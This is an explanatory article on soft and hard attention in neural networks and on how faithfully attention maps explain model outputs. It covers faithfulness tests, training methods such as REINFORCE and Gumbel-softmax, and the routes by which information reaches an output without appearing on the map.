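# Soft and Hard Attention as Explanations of Neural Network Outputs: How Faithful Are They?

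## What attention maps show and what makes one faithful

Attention is a mechanism in a neural network that gives some parts of an input more influence than others on the output. These parts, called regions here, can be patches of an image, cells in the grid of features that a network computes from an image, or words in a text. An attention map displays the weights or selections that a model assigns to its regions, usually as a bright overlay on a picture or as shading behind words. People read it to find out which regions influenced the output. *AnswerMap* (2026) ranks attention weights as the most common way to do this for transformers, the architecture behind most current language and vision models. Engineers still rely on the weights for debugging, according to *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), even though researchers dispute whether the weights reveal what caused an output.

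Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "wolf" and its attention map is bright only over the animal. An auditor still has to establish whether the animal drove the label, because the classifier may have relied on the background, such as snow. *Noise or Signal* (2020) reports that image classifiers trained on backgrounds alone, with the objects removed, reached around 40–50% accuracy, compared with 11% for random guessing, so backgrounds carry a lot of information about the objects in front of them.

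### Soft and hard attention

The wolf photograph can be divided into the head, the body, the snow and some trees. The network computes a list of numbers describing each region, and soft attention then takes a weighted average of these lists. If the weights are 0.55 for the head, 0.25 for the body, 0.15 for the snow and 0.05 for the trees, information from all four regions reaches the next stage, though little of it comes from the trees, and the map shows four levels of brightness.

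Hard attention selects regions instead of averaging over them. It might pass on the numbers for the head and leave out the other three regions, so the map is one lit square. In many such models, a selector chooses the regions and a separate predictor produces the output from what the selector passes on. Hard attention also needs different training from soft attention, because a selection, unlike an average, does not change smoothly as the weights change.

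In *Show, Attend and Tell*, Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015) built both soft and hard attention into a system that captions images word by word. In the soft version, a region's weight is its share in the blend, and in the hard version it is the probability that the region is the right place to focus for the next word. They drew a map for each word of a caption, and many of the maps fell neatly over the object the word names. They also used the maps to get a sense of why some captions were wrong.

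### Faithfulness, and three properties people mistake for it

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. An attention map is faithful to the degree that it shows what actually drove the output. In the paper's example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's real reasoning. An explanation that is convincing but unfaithful may be the worst outcome.

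Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that human judgement can't measure faithfulness, since a person who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. An explanation can also help users make better decisions without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers that came with highlighted content words and would do better at their task, even though none of the highlights showed what the model had relied on.

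Plausibility and faithfulness also diverge in real measurements. In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) assembled seven text datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer. Using one trained classifier per dataset, they ranked the words of each input in several ways, including by attention weight and by LIME, a method that perturbs the input many times and fits a simple model to the results. On movie reviews, the attention ranking agreed better with the human markings (0.417 against 0.280 for LIME, on a scale where a random ranking got 0.259). However, deleting the words that attention ranked highest lowered the classifier's confidence by only 0.129 on average, while deleting LIME's top words lowered it by 0.187. So the ranking that agreed better with people was less closely tied to the output. LIME has some advantage in a deletion test because it builds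 its ranking from perturbed inputs. A plain gradient-based ranking, which lacks that advantage, scored only slightly higher than attention, at 0.142. The gap in agreement with people was wider on a dataset of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, where attention scored 0.525 and every other ranking about 0.07, but the classifier there was poor and deleting words by any ranking barely changed its confidence.

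Correct localisation, meaning that the bright area sits on the right object, is easy to confuse with faithfulness because it looks objective. The map either falls inside a ground-truth outline or it doesn't. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, tested the connection between the two on 3,064 brain scans from 233 patients with three types of tumour. Their heat maps come from gradients computed after the prediction, not from attention weights, but the same question applies. They added a training term that rewards a network when its heat map moves with the image during flips and crops. The brightest pixel then fell inside the tumour in 36.02% of cases, up from 27.24%.

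The three faithfulness measures showed no consistent gain or loss. Restoring pixels to a blank image, brightest first, recovered the predicted label somewhat better than before (0.78 against 0.73). Removing pixels in the same order reduced confidence less than before (0.41 against 0.36, where lower is better). A measure that removes whole patches stayed at 0.57. These differences are no bigger than the spread between the five splits of the data. Akter and colleagues also point to earlier work in which tumour type could be predicted on this dataset from information outside the tumour, such as the surrounding anatomy. If a network uses such cues, a heat map that fits the tumour more closely would, in a sense, be a worse explanation of its predictions.

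Localisation and faithfulness may still improve together. *CAMAL* (2026), which uses object outlines to train a vision model's attention, measured the two separately and reports gains in both. Better localisation alone would not have supported the claim about faithfulness.

Accuracy describes a model's output, not its attention map, so a wrong label can have a faithful explanation. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) describes a deliberately bad classifier trained on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further images, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like. When it mislabelled a husky on snow as a wolf, the explanation highlighted the snow rather than the animal, which was a good account of what the classifier had done. The explanations also helped people judge the classifier.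 Of 27 people who saw its predictions, 10 trusted it before seeing the explanations and 3 did afterwards, while the number who named snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

### Measuring sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Researchers can't observe a network's "reasoning process" directly and compare the map with it, so they use indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating these tests as an open problem, with conclusions that vary across tasks and models. Two of the most common tests are simple enough to do by hand. Both keep or remove the highlighted regions and measure how the probability of the model's original predicted class changes.

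Write p(all) for that probability when the model receives the whole input, p(highlighted) when it receives only the highlighted regions, and p(rest) when it receives everything except the highlighted regions. DeYoung and colleagues define:

comprehensiveness = p(all) − p(rest)

sufficiency = p(all) − p(highlighted)

Comprehensiveness is high when removing the highlighted regions changes the output a lot. Sufficiency, in this form, is good when it is close to zero, because the highlighted regions alone then preserve the output. Readers comparing papers should check the sign, because *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) flips it for sufficiency so that higher is better.

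This example uses the wolf photograph again, with a map that highlights the head and body. The table gives invented probabilities of "wolf" for two classifiers that both produce this map.

| Regions the classifier receives | Classifier that relies on snow | Classifier with two cues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All four | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Head and body only | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| Snow and trees only | 0.80 | 0.86 |

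For the classifier that relies on snow, comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10 and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55. Removing the animal barely changes the output, and the animal alone is not enough to reproduce it, so the map fails both tests even though it highlights the animal exactly. A map that highlighted the snow and trees instead would score 0.55 for comprehensiveness and 0.10 for sufficiency, which is much better on both.

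The classifier with two cues gives a mixed result. Sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02, close to ideal, but comprehensiveness is only 0.90 − 0.86 = 0.04. Either the animal or the scenery is enough for the label, so removing one of them changes little. An auditor would need both tests to learn that the highlighted region is sufficient for the label but not necessary.

A soft map gives every region some weight, so researchers have to choose a cut-off for what counts as highlighted. DeYoung and colleagues either take as many top-weighted words as people marked on average in that dataset, or average the scores over several cut-offs, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%. Hsia and colleagues point out another problem: a text with pieces cut out doesn't resemble a natural document, so the model's confidence may fall because the input is strange rather than because something important is missing.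 The same applies to a photograph with two blank quarters.

For these reasons, a single number can't show that a map is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any explanation short of the full model loses information, so there will always be some input on which it misleads. In their view, it makes more sense to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input than to try to certify it as faithful.

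### Three claims a map may have to support

Much of the confusion over attention maps comes from treating three claims about a region as one.

*The model could use this region.* This claim means that the region alone contains enough information for the model to reach its output. A sufficiency score near zero is evidence for it. For the classifier with two cues, each half of the photograph passes this test. Passing doesn't show that the model relied on the region when it had the whole picture.

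To say that the model used a region is to say that its output on this particular input depended on what the region contained. Testing this requires removing or altering the region while leaving the rest of the input unchanged, as comprehensiveness does. A large change in the output supports the claim, though the model may be reacting to how unusual the altered input is. A small change is harder to interpret, because the model may be using a second cue in place of the missing one.

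People often take a mostly dark map to mean that *the model used nothing else*, which is by far the most demanding of the three claims. It requires the output to stay the same whatever the other regions contain, including evidence for a different label. Blanking out the rest once, as the sufficiency test does, is a weak check. *Noise or Signal* used a harder one, which put objects on backgrounds from randomly chosen classes and compared accuracy with that on objects whose backgrounds matched their class. The background could make classifiers get the label wrong even when the object was in plain view.

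*Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022), an overview of the debate, quotes Wiegreffe and Pinter's defence of attention as "an explanation, not the explanation". That position is reasonable for someone studying models. It is not enough for an auditor who needs to rule out the snow, because several explanations may fit the same output and the snow may feature in one of them.

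### The case for soft maps and the case for hard ones

Soft and hard attention maps are working parts of the model, which gives them one advantage over explanations that an outside method computes afterwards. *HexMIL* (2026), a detector of AI-manipulated CT scans built on soft attention, makes this argument for its own maps. *EVA* (2026) makes it for hard attention, as a way to build vision models whose decision process people can inspect by construction. This is a good reason to expect more from such maps, but Jacovi and Goldberg caution that "inherently interpretable" remains a claim until somebody tests it, with the same tests that apply to any other explanation.

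A soft attention map shows the exact weights that multiply the regions' features before the next stage receives them. Obtaining these weights requires no extra computation, and they give one value per region for every input. The first doubt is that the weights act at only one point in the computation, on representations that may already contain information from other parts of the input. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) raises this doubt about text models.

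Hard attention offers a stronger guarantee, at least in principle. If the predictor receives only the wolf's head, the snow is not part of its input, and DeYoung and colleagues call such explanations faithful by construction. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) accept that unselected words take no part in the final prediction, and they describe how a developer would like to use this to sort each error into a wrong choice of evidence or a wrong conclusion from the right evidence. But they worry that the choice itself can carry the answer to the predictor, whatever the selected region contains, while the selector's reasons for choosing stay hidden.

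## How soft and hard attention are computed and trained

In the captioning system of Xu and colleagues, soft and hard attention use the same image features and score regions in the same way. They differ only in how they turn the resulting weights into the input for the next stage. That step determines how much of the image reaches the prediction and which training methods will work.

### From region features to a context vector

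A pretrained image network first turns the photograph into a grid of 14 by 14 cells. Each cell holds 512 numbers and counts as one region, so there are 196 regions, although the areas of the photograph behind neighbouring cells overlap heavily. A recurrent network, which carries a running state from one word to the next, then writes the caption. Each word takes three steps:

1. A small scoring network takes the features xᵢ of region i, together with the current state, and gives the region a score eᵢ.
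2. A softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1: wᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ). These weights are the attention map.
3. The weights and the features produce a single list of 512 numbers, the context vector z. The network predicts the next word from z, its state and the previous word.

The state reflects the words so far, so the map for "dog" depends on both the photograph and the earlier words in the caption. In both the soft and hard versions, the starting state comes from the average of all 196 regions' features.

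Soft attention sets the context vector to a weighted average:

z = Σᵢ wᵢ xᵢ

Hard attention draws one region s at random, using the weights as probabilities, and passes on that region's features alone:

z = xₛ

The soft context vector is the expected value of the hard one. If regions are sampled repeatedly using the attention weights as probabilities, the average of their features approaches the soft vector.

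Soft attention is straightforward to train because a small change in a score slightly changes the weights, then the blend, and then the prediction. Backpropagation, the standard method for tracing an error back to the parameters that contributed to it, can therefore reach the scoring network.

Xu and colleagues also added two features to the soft version that affect how its maps should be read. The first is a penalty that pushes each region's total weight, summed over all the words of the caption, towards 1. A ten-word caption has a total weight of only 10 to spread over 196 regions, so the regions cannot all reach 1, and in practice the penalty encourages the model to spread its attention over the whole image. Some of the brightness in a corner of the picture may come from this penalty. The second feature is a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the whole context vector. The weights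 add up to 1 whatever the gate's value, so a word's map can be bright over the dog even when a gate near zero has removed most of the image information used to predict that word.

Hard attention breaks this chain because the selected region doesn't change smoothly with the weights. Raising a region's weight from 0.60 to 0.61 leaves nearly all draws unchanged and switches a few to a different region, so backpropagation can't get a usable gradient from a single draw. Training therefore needs an objective that is smooth in the weights.

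### Three objectives on one example

If the selector picks region i with probability wᵢ, and the predictor, reading only that region, assigns probability pᵢ to the correct output, then the overall probability of the correct output is Σᵢ wᵢ pᵢ. Marginal-likelihood training maximises the logarithm of that sum. It needs no sampling, but it requires computing every term. This is practical when the model picks one region out of ten, but not for captions, where each word brings a new choice. *On the Learning Dynamics of Attention Networks* (Vashisht and Ramaswamy, 2023) gives the example of a five-word caption over 196 regions, which allows 196⁵ sequences of choices, or about 290 billion.

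For the hard version, Xu and colleagues use a lower bound on the same quantity:

Σᵢ wᵢ log pᵢ ≤ log Σᵢ wᵢ pᵢ

For a caption, i stands for a whole sequence of regions. The inequality holds because the logarithm is concave, so an average of logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average. The left-hand side is therefore a lower bound on the right-hand side, and training can raise that bound. The left-hand side is also an average over draws, so a handful of samples can estimate it.

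Soft attention also approximates the marginal likelihood, by averaging the features before the predictor instead of averaging the predictions after it. Xu and colleagues justify this by noting that if the predictor's logits (its raw output scores) are linear in the features, then predicting from the averaged features gives a normalised geometric mean of the single-region predictions. They then rely on an earlier result that this geometric mean is close to the arithmetic mean. Their network isn't exactly linear, so they also need a first-order approximation.

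Vashisht and Ramaswamy write the three objectives side by side as losses for a classifier with a selector and a predictor. Each loss has a matching way of making predictions after training.

| Objective | Loss on one example | Predictor runs per example | Prediction after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soft | −log p(correct, given Σᵢ wᵢ xᵢ) | One | From the blend |
| Hard | −Σᵢ wᵢ log pᵢ | One per region, or one per sampled region | From the top-weighted region alone |
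| Marginal likelihood | −log Σᵢ wᵢ pᵢ | One per region | Weighted average of the single-region predictions |

For example, a yes/no classifier might have three regions with attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and logits that are linear in the features. The predictor gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 from region 1 alone, 0.2 from region 2 alone and 0.5 from region 3 alone. Region 1 is therefore good evidence, region 2 is misleading, and region 3 is uninformative.

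For the soft loss, we convert the probabilities to logits, log(p / (1 − p)), which gives 2.20, −1.39 and 0. Their weighted average is 0.6 × 2.20 − 0.3 × 1.39 + 0 = 0.90, which corresponds to a probability of 0.71. The loss is −log 0.71 = 0.34.

The marginal-likelihood loss averages the probabilities themselves, which gives 0.54 + 0.06 + 0.05 = 0.65 and a loss of −log 0.65 = 0.43. Xu and colleagues treat the geometric and ordinary means as close, and here they are 0.71 and 0.65.

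The hard loss averages the separate losses of 0.105, 1.609 and 0.693, which gives 0.063 + 0.483 + 0.069 = 0.62. Most of it comes from region 2. Attending to misleading evidence even occasionally raises this loss substantially. Under the marginal likelihood, such evidence adds little to the sum, and in the soft blend the strong logit of region 1 outweighs it. Training therefore pushes soft attention less strongly to concentrate its weights.

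In this set-up, the hard loss is never lower than the soft or marginal loss, but either of those two can be lower than the other. For example, if two equally weighted regions give the correct class probabilities of 0.99 and 0.0001, the blend gives it a probability of 0.09, while the average of the two predictions is about 0.50, so the soft loss is higher than the marginal loss. The three losses are equal when one region has all the weight, but Vashisht and Ramaswamy note that training doesn't start there, because an untrained selector gives every region roughly the same weight.

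### One REINFORCE update by hand

Differentiating the lower bound produces two terms, because a parameter can affect the weights, the predictions or both. With the identity ∂wᵢ = wᵢ ∂log wᵢ, they fit into one average:

∂ Σᵢ wᵢ log pᵢ = Σᵢ wᵢ (∂log pᵢ + log pᵢ · ∂log wᵢ)

The right-hand side weights each bracket by the chance of drawing that region, so drawing one region s and computing only its bracket gives the correct gradient on average. The first part of the bracket is ordinary backpropagation, which trains the predictor on the drawn region. The second part is REINFORCE, which multiplies a reward, here log pₛ, by the change in parameters that would make drawing s more likely. With softmax weights, that change raises the score of region s by 1 − wₛ and lowers every other region's score by that region's weight.

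Suppose the model draws region 1, which is both the most likely region and the best one. The reward is log 0.9 = −0.105, and the update to the three scores is −0.105 × (0.4, −0.3, −0.1), or about (−0.04, +0.03, +0.01), so the score of the best region goes down. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so a draw never raises the score of the region drawn. Region 1's score rises relative to the others only over many draws, because the other regions receive more negative rewards. The exact gradient, which takes all three regions into account, is (+0.31, −0.30, −0.01).

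Subtracting a baseline from the reward fixes most of this problem. It doesn't bias the result. The weights always add up to 1, so the average of ∂log wᵢ over draws is zero, and multiplying it by a constant still gives zero. A natural baseline is the expected reward, which is −0.62 in this example. The reward for region 1 is 0.51 higher than that, so the update now has the right sign. The table gives the update for each possible draw.

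| Region drawn | Chance | Change in the three scores, no baseline | Change in the three scores, with baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.6 | −0.04, +0.03, +0.01 | +0.20, −0.15, −0.05 |
| 2 | 0.3 | +0.97, −1.13, +0.16 | +0.60, −0.70, +0.10 |
| 3 | 0.1 | +0.42, +0.21, −0.62 | +0.05, +0.02, −0.07 |
| Average over draws (exact gradient) | | +0.31, −0.30, −0.01 | +0.31, −0.30, −0.01 |

After one full step along the exact gradient, the weight on region 1 rises from 0.60 to 0.72. A step based on a draw of region 1 takes it to 0.68 with the baseline and 0.58 without. The baseline reduces the noise in the first score from a standard deviation of 0.45 to 0.20, which is still large relative to the true value of 0.31.

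Some noise will always remain, because a draw gives no information about how the other regions would have done. The noise is worse with a sequence of draws. For a caption, the reward is the log-likelihood of the whole sentence, so every region drawn along the way gets the same credit or blame, including those that made no difference.

Soft attention and marginal-likelihood training don't have this problem. One backward pass computes their exact gradients, which for the same example are about (+0.22, −0.20, −0.03) and (+0.23, −0.21, −0.02).

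### A "hard" model that was soft half the time

Xu and colleagues reduce the noise in three ways. The first is a baseline like the one above. Because the true expected reward is unknown in practice, they use a running average instead. After each batch of captions, the new baseline is 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the latest log-likelihood. This single average for all images can be fairly inaccurate for an unusually easy or difficult one.

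The second remedy adds the entropy of the weights to the objective. Entropy is high when the weights are spread out, so this term makes the selector less likely to settle on one region before trying the others. It also makes the maps somewhat more diffuse than training on captioning alone would.

The third remedy matters most to anyone relying on the word "hard". For each image, with probability 0.5, it replaces the drawn region with its expected value, which is the soft blend. So in about half of its training, the "hard" captioner read a weighted average of all 196 regions, as the soft one did.

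A model trained this way can still use hard attention when it writes a caption. If it draws a single region, the features of the other 195 stay out of that context vector. But the predictor has learned to predict from blends as well as single regions, and training has used the weights as mixing proportions as well as probabilities. An auditor therefore can't infer from the label "hard" what the model does on a given input, and would need to check in the code whether it draws a region, takes the top-weighted one or blends them all when it runs. The average that sets the starting state is a second exception, and it applies to every caption.

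The caption scores are also a comparison between a soft model and a hybrid. BLEU-4 measures overlap with human captions in runs of up to four words, and METEOR is another measure of agreement with human captions. Higher is better for both.

| Dataset | BLEU-4, soft | BLEU-4, hard | METEOR, soft | METEOR, hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flickr8k | 19.5 | 21.3 | 18.93 | 20.30 |
| Flickr30k | 19.1 | 19.9 | 18.49 | 18.46 |
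| COCO | 24.3 | 25.0 | 23.90 | 23.04 |

Hard attention scores higher than soft attention on BLEU-4 on all three datasets, but soft attention has the higher METEOR score on COCO, the largest of the three. The gaps are small, and the scores are reported without the variation across repeated training runs, so they aren't enough to rank the two mechanisms.

### The Recurrent Attention Model

The captioner computes features for the whole image and then selects among them. A year earlier, Mnih, Heess and colleagues (2014), in *Recurrent Models of Visual Attention*, had applied hard attention to the pixels themselves. Their Recurrent Attention Model classifies an image from a short series of glimpses:

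1. A *glimpse sensor* cuts a small square patch out of the image around the current location. It can add further patches with the same centre, each twice as wide as the last, and shrink them all to the same number of pixels, so that detail fades with distance from the centre.
2. A *glimpse network* combines the patch with the coordinates of the location into a list of 256 numbers.
3. A recurrent network merges this list with its previous state, which summarises the glimpses so far.
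4. A *location network* reads the state and outputs the centre of a bell-shaped distribution. The next location is a random draw from it, and the cycle starts again.
5. After the last glimpse, a classifier reads the state and outputs a label. The reward is 1 if the label is correct and 0 if it isn't.

Backpropagation trains the classifier, the recurrent network and the glimpse network, because the correct label is available during training. REINFORCE trains only the location network, because the correct locations are unknown. The baseline is a learned prediction of the reward. If it is 0.9 and the label is right, every location in the series becomes slightly more likely. If the label is wrong, every location becomes less likely, and the update is weighted nine times as heavily. A useless glimpse in a successful series receives the same credit as the glimpse that determined the label.

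On MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, Mnih and colleagues used a plain 8-by-8 patch, too small to hold a whole digit. The patch's first location was always random.

| Glimpses | Test error |
| --- | --- |
| 1 (random location) | 42.85% |
| 2 | 6.27% |
| 3 | 2.70% |
| 4 | 1.73% |
| 5 | 1.55% |
| 6 | 1.29% |
| 7 | 1.47% |

A conventional network that received the whole digit had an error of 1.35%, so six glimpses were enough to match it. Six patches contain at most 384 of the 784 pixels, so at least half of the image never entered the model. In this experiment, the model used no pixels outside its glimpses.

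On the larger, cluttered 100-by-100 images, the model's error with eight glimpses was 10.83%, against 16.51% for a small convolutional network. Each glimpse consisted of 12-by-12 patches at four scales, the widest spanning 96 by 96 pixels, so a glimpse near the centre covered about 92% of the image, though coarsely. A map would leave out most of what the model received if it marked each glimpse as a small square, which is the natural way to draw it.

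Location policies were also difficult to train. When Mnih and colleagues had the model choose from a fixed list of locations, they found it difficult to learn policies with more than 25 options. Harvey, Teng and Wood (2019), in *Near-Optimal Glimpse Sequences for Improved Hard Attention Neural Network Training*, attribute the difficulty of scaling such models beyond simple tasks like digits to REINFORCE's noisy gradients. When they trained a Recurrent Attention Model on photographs of faces, its first glimpse settled on the same location for every image, as expected, because the model chooses that location before receiving any input. But the later glimpses were spread almost uniformly over the image, as if the location network had learned very little. Maps from such a model would still show exactly which pixels it received, but not that it had selected them for being informative.

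### Hard selection without REINFORCE, and soft attention with rewards

REINFORCE is one of several ways to train hard attention, though it is common enough that people sometimes treat it as part of the definition. An auditor should record how a model selects separately from how it learned to select.

When hard attention picks one region from a moderate number, the model can marginalise, which means making a separate prediction from each region and averaging the predictions with the attention weights. Every operation is differentiable, so backpropagation trains the whole network. *Progressive Attention Networks for Visual Attribute Prediction* (Seo, Lin and colleagues, 2016) uses this method for a task in which the network names the colour of a given digit in a cluttered image. With the same underlying image network, hard attention trained this way was slightly less accurate than soft attention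 on plain black backgrounds (81.84% against 82.94%) and slightly more accurate when the background contained distracting fragments (78.49% against 75.73%) or natural scenes (55.84% against 53.77%).

The word "hard" needs qualifying here too. Each prediction reads one location's features, but the final answer averages all the predictions, so no location is withheld from the output. Seo and colleagues say that marginalisation removes the hard selection process. Getting the stronger guarantee would require running the trained model on its top-weighted region alone and checking that it remains accurate.

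*Continuous relaxations* replace the random draw with something almost as sharp that still has a slope. The best-known one, Gumbel-softmax, adds random noise to the scores and divides the totals by a "temperature" before taking the softmax. For example, if the scores are the logarithms of the earlier weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the noise is 0.2, 1.1 and −0.4, region 2 has the highest total. At a temperature of 1, the resulting weights are 0.43, 0.53 and 0.04, which is an ordinary soft blend with noise in it. At 0.1, they are 0.11, 0.89 and practically 0. The selection becomes fully hard only in the limit of zero temperature, where the slope disappears again. Developers can lower the temperature gradually, or pass on a discrete choice and use the smooth version only to compute gradients. Either way, the setting that matters in an audit is the one at which the finished model runs, because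 a weight of 0.11 still lets through information from a region that the map may show as dark.

*Supervised glimpses.* If someone supplies good locations, the selector can learn them by supervised training. Harvey and colleagues compute such locations for part of the training set. For every candidate glimpse, they estimate how uncertain the class would remain after taking it. This requires a classifier that works on partly hidden images and a collection of 1.5 million generated images, from which they retrieve plausible completions of what the earlier glimpses revealed. They pick the location that leaves the least uncertainty and repeat the process for the next glimpse. The location network then learns from these sequences by backpropagation and from the remaining images by REINFORCE. Training was faster, accuracy was competitive, and the later glimpses on faces covered the salient areas instead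 of scattering. However, a selector trained to imitate good locations will produce sensible-looking maps partly because the supplied locations were sensible, whether or not its own predictor makes much use of the content there.

Soft attention can also be used in a model trained by reinforcement learning. *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (Mott, Zoran and colleagues, 2019) puts it inside an agent that learned to play 57 Atari games from rewards. At each step, a recurrent network produces four queries. Each query gives a weight to every location on the screen, and the network receives the resulting weighted averages. Reinforcement learning handles the sampling of moves, but the agent never samples a location, so gradients pass through the attention weights by ordinary backpropagation. The agent's median score was 407% of the human level, compared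 with 284% for a feedforward network without the attention bottleneck.

Mott and colleagues report that the weights outside the attended areas were very close to zero, so maps from this soft model could be mistaken for hard attention maps. They also inserted an extra fish into the screen of an underwater shooting game, at a time and place where none had appeared in training. The agent's attention moved to the fish, and the agent fired at it. This is better evidence than the map alone that attended objects affect the agent's actions, though it is one example in one game.

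### Training hard visual attention in 2025 and 2026

Current systems still rely mostly on policy gradients, the family of methods that includes REINFORCE. Hassler, Henrich and colleagues (2026) identify three approaches in their review, *FoAViS*. Some models follow a fixed rule, such as looking next where the network's internal features are most uncertain. Others predict coordinates and extract a smooth window around them, so that backpropagation reaches the location directly. The rest draw locations at random from a learned distribution. Both the cropping and the drawing have differentiable versions, but Hassler and colleagues report that researchers use policy gradients more often because they have found random policies easier to optimise in practice. The noise in policy gradients has therefore been less of an obstacle than it seemed in the 2010s.

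Much of the progress has come from better rewards. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Emulating Human-like Adaptive Vision for Efficient and Flexible Machine Visual Perception*, prove that for a whole series of glimpses and any task loss, the gradient of the expected loss splits into two parts, as in the three-region example. One part trains the features by ordinary backpropagation, and the other is a policy gradient whose reward is the negative loss. Their system, AdaptiveNN, then rewards each glimpse for the improvement it brings, not just for a correct label at the end, which assigns credit more directly to individual glimpses. A second network predicts how much further looking would help, and this prediction serves as the baseline during training and determines when the finished model stops. Wang and colleagues train AdaptiveNN on ImageNet, a benchmark of 1.28 million photographs in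 1,000 categories, and report that it cuts computation by a factor of 4 to 8 on seven recognition benchmarks with no loss of accuracy.

*Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2026) extends AdaptiveNN so that the policy chooses each crop's width as well as its location. The policy learns by PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits how much one update can change the policy. The reward is the drop in classification loss from one glimpse to the next, and separate supervised losses train the rest of the network. On ImageNet, the model can stop early and keep an accuracy of 81.9% while using an average of 2.45 out of 4 crops. An auditor would therefore need the number of crops, and the position and width of each, to know what the model received.

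*FoAViS* draws each location from a grid of 64 by 64 cells, which gives 4,096 options, far more than the 25 that the 2014 model failed with. Its reward is also the drop in loss. Hassler and colleagues standardise the rewards within each batch, which acts as a baseline and stops the large gains from early glimpses from outweighing the later ones. The training loss is the sum of a task loss and a policy loss. The policy loss updates only the small network that chooses locations, and the task loss updates everything else.

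*Why We Look Where We Look* (2026) trains the gaze of a vision-language model by REINFORCE. To reduce the noise in training, it subtracts the average reward of the batch and also spreads the credit for a location over the neighbouring patches, on the grounds that nearby patches tend to reveal similar things. This smoothing makes learning more stable, but it also makes the resulting probability map smoother, so a soft halo around an object may come from the training rule and not from the image.

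Hassler and colleagues tested how much learned glimpse locations improve accuracy. With four glimpses, their model reaches 68.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 63.7% for a version trained and run with random locations. Giving the learned model random locations lowers its accuracy to 63.3%. Its output therefore depends on the glimpse locations, at least on average, although part of the drop may occur because the network has specialised in the kind of view its own policy provides. The first glimpse, which is always at the centre of the image, gives 58.8% accuracy on its own, and the three glimpses chosen by the policy add just under ten points.

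That high starting point has to do with how much a modern glimpse contains. In *FoAViS*, each glimpse samples the image densely at the glimpse's centre and more and more sparsely further out, and even a glimpse centred on a corner reaches the opposite side of the image. AdaptiveNN and the extension by Li and colleagues both begin with a low-resolution view of the whole image. These designs help the policy find useful places to look. They also mean that the boxes or dots on the map mark where the model received fine detail, although it received a coarse version of everything else too.

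## Tracing information that gets past the map

A coarse view of the surroundings is one of several routes by which information can reach a model's output without appearing on its attention map. An auditor can find these routes before running any test, by reading the model's code and working backwards from the output:

1. Write down everything that the final stage reads.
2. For each item, find out what the model computes it from, and continue back to the raw pixels or words.
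3. Mark the paths that pass through the attention weights or the selection. The map covers only these.
4. For each marked path, work out how much of the raw input can influence one region's features.

People tend to forget the paths through a recurrent network's starting state, connections that skip the attention step, earlier outputs that the model reads back in, and the coordinates of a selected region.

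### What the captioner reads

Xu and colleagues' captioner predicts each word from the context vector, the recurrent state and the previous word. The state carries information from two sources, so information can reach the prediction by four paths.

| Path to the predicted word | What it can carry | On this word's map? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Context vector | Features of the blended or selected regions | Yes |
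| Starting value of the state | The average of all 196 regions | No |
| Later updates of the state | Context vectors for earlier words | Only on those words' maps |
| Previous word | Whatever led the captioner to choose that word | No |

The starting value matters most for the hard version. Averaging all the regions loses the picture's layout but can still preserve the fact that it contains a lot of snow. So even if the captioner samples a single region for each word, the other 195 have already contributed to the state, and the map cannot show their contribution.

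### How much of the photograph one cell covers

The map covers only the information that passes through the context vector, and even that information can come from outside the squares the map highlights. The receptive field of each of the 196 cells, the area of the original image that can influence it, is much larger than the square the cell occupies on the map.

The image network is VGG-19, which has blocks of 3-by-3 convolutions with a pooling step between blocks. A 3-by-3 convolution includes one neighbour on each side, so it widens the receptive field by twice the current spacing between cells. A 2-by-2 pooling step widens the field by one spacing and then doubles the spacing.

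| Stage | Width of receptive field after each layer (pixels) | Spacing between cells (pixels) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Block 1, two convolutions | 3, 5 | 1 |
| Pooling | 6 | 2 |
| Block 2, two convolutions | 10, 14 | 2 |
| Pooling | 16 | 4 |
| Block 3, four convolutions | 24, 32, 40, 48 | 4 |
| Pooling | 52 | 8 |
| Block 4, four convolutions | 68, 84, 100, 116 | 8 |
| Pooling | 124 | 16 |
| Block 5, four convolutions | 156, 188, 220, 252 | 16 |

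The network's input is 224 pixels wide, so a 252-pixel field covers more than the whole width of the image. The field is 252 pixels wide if the features come from the last convolution of block 5, which is the most natural reading of the paper's description. If they come from the fourth pooling step, the earliest point at which the grid is 14 by 14, the field is 124 pixels wide, which is still more than half the width of the image.

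Receptive fields near the border extend past the edge of the image, so cells differ in how much of the image they cover. Each of the four cells in the middle of the grid can receive information from every pixel. A corner cell covers a square of 134 by 134 pixels, or 36% of the image, and the average over all cells is about 65%. The map, however, shows each cell as a 16-by-16-pixel square, half a percent of the image, with some blurring. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the fields are "highly overlapping".

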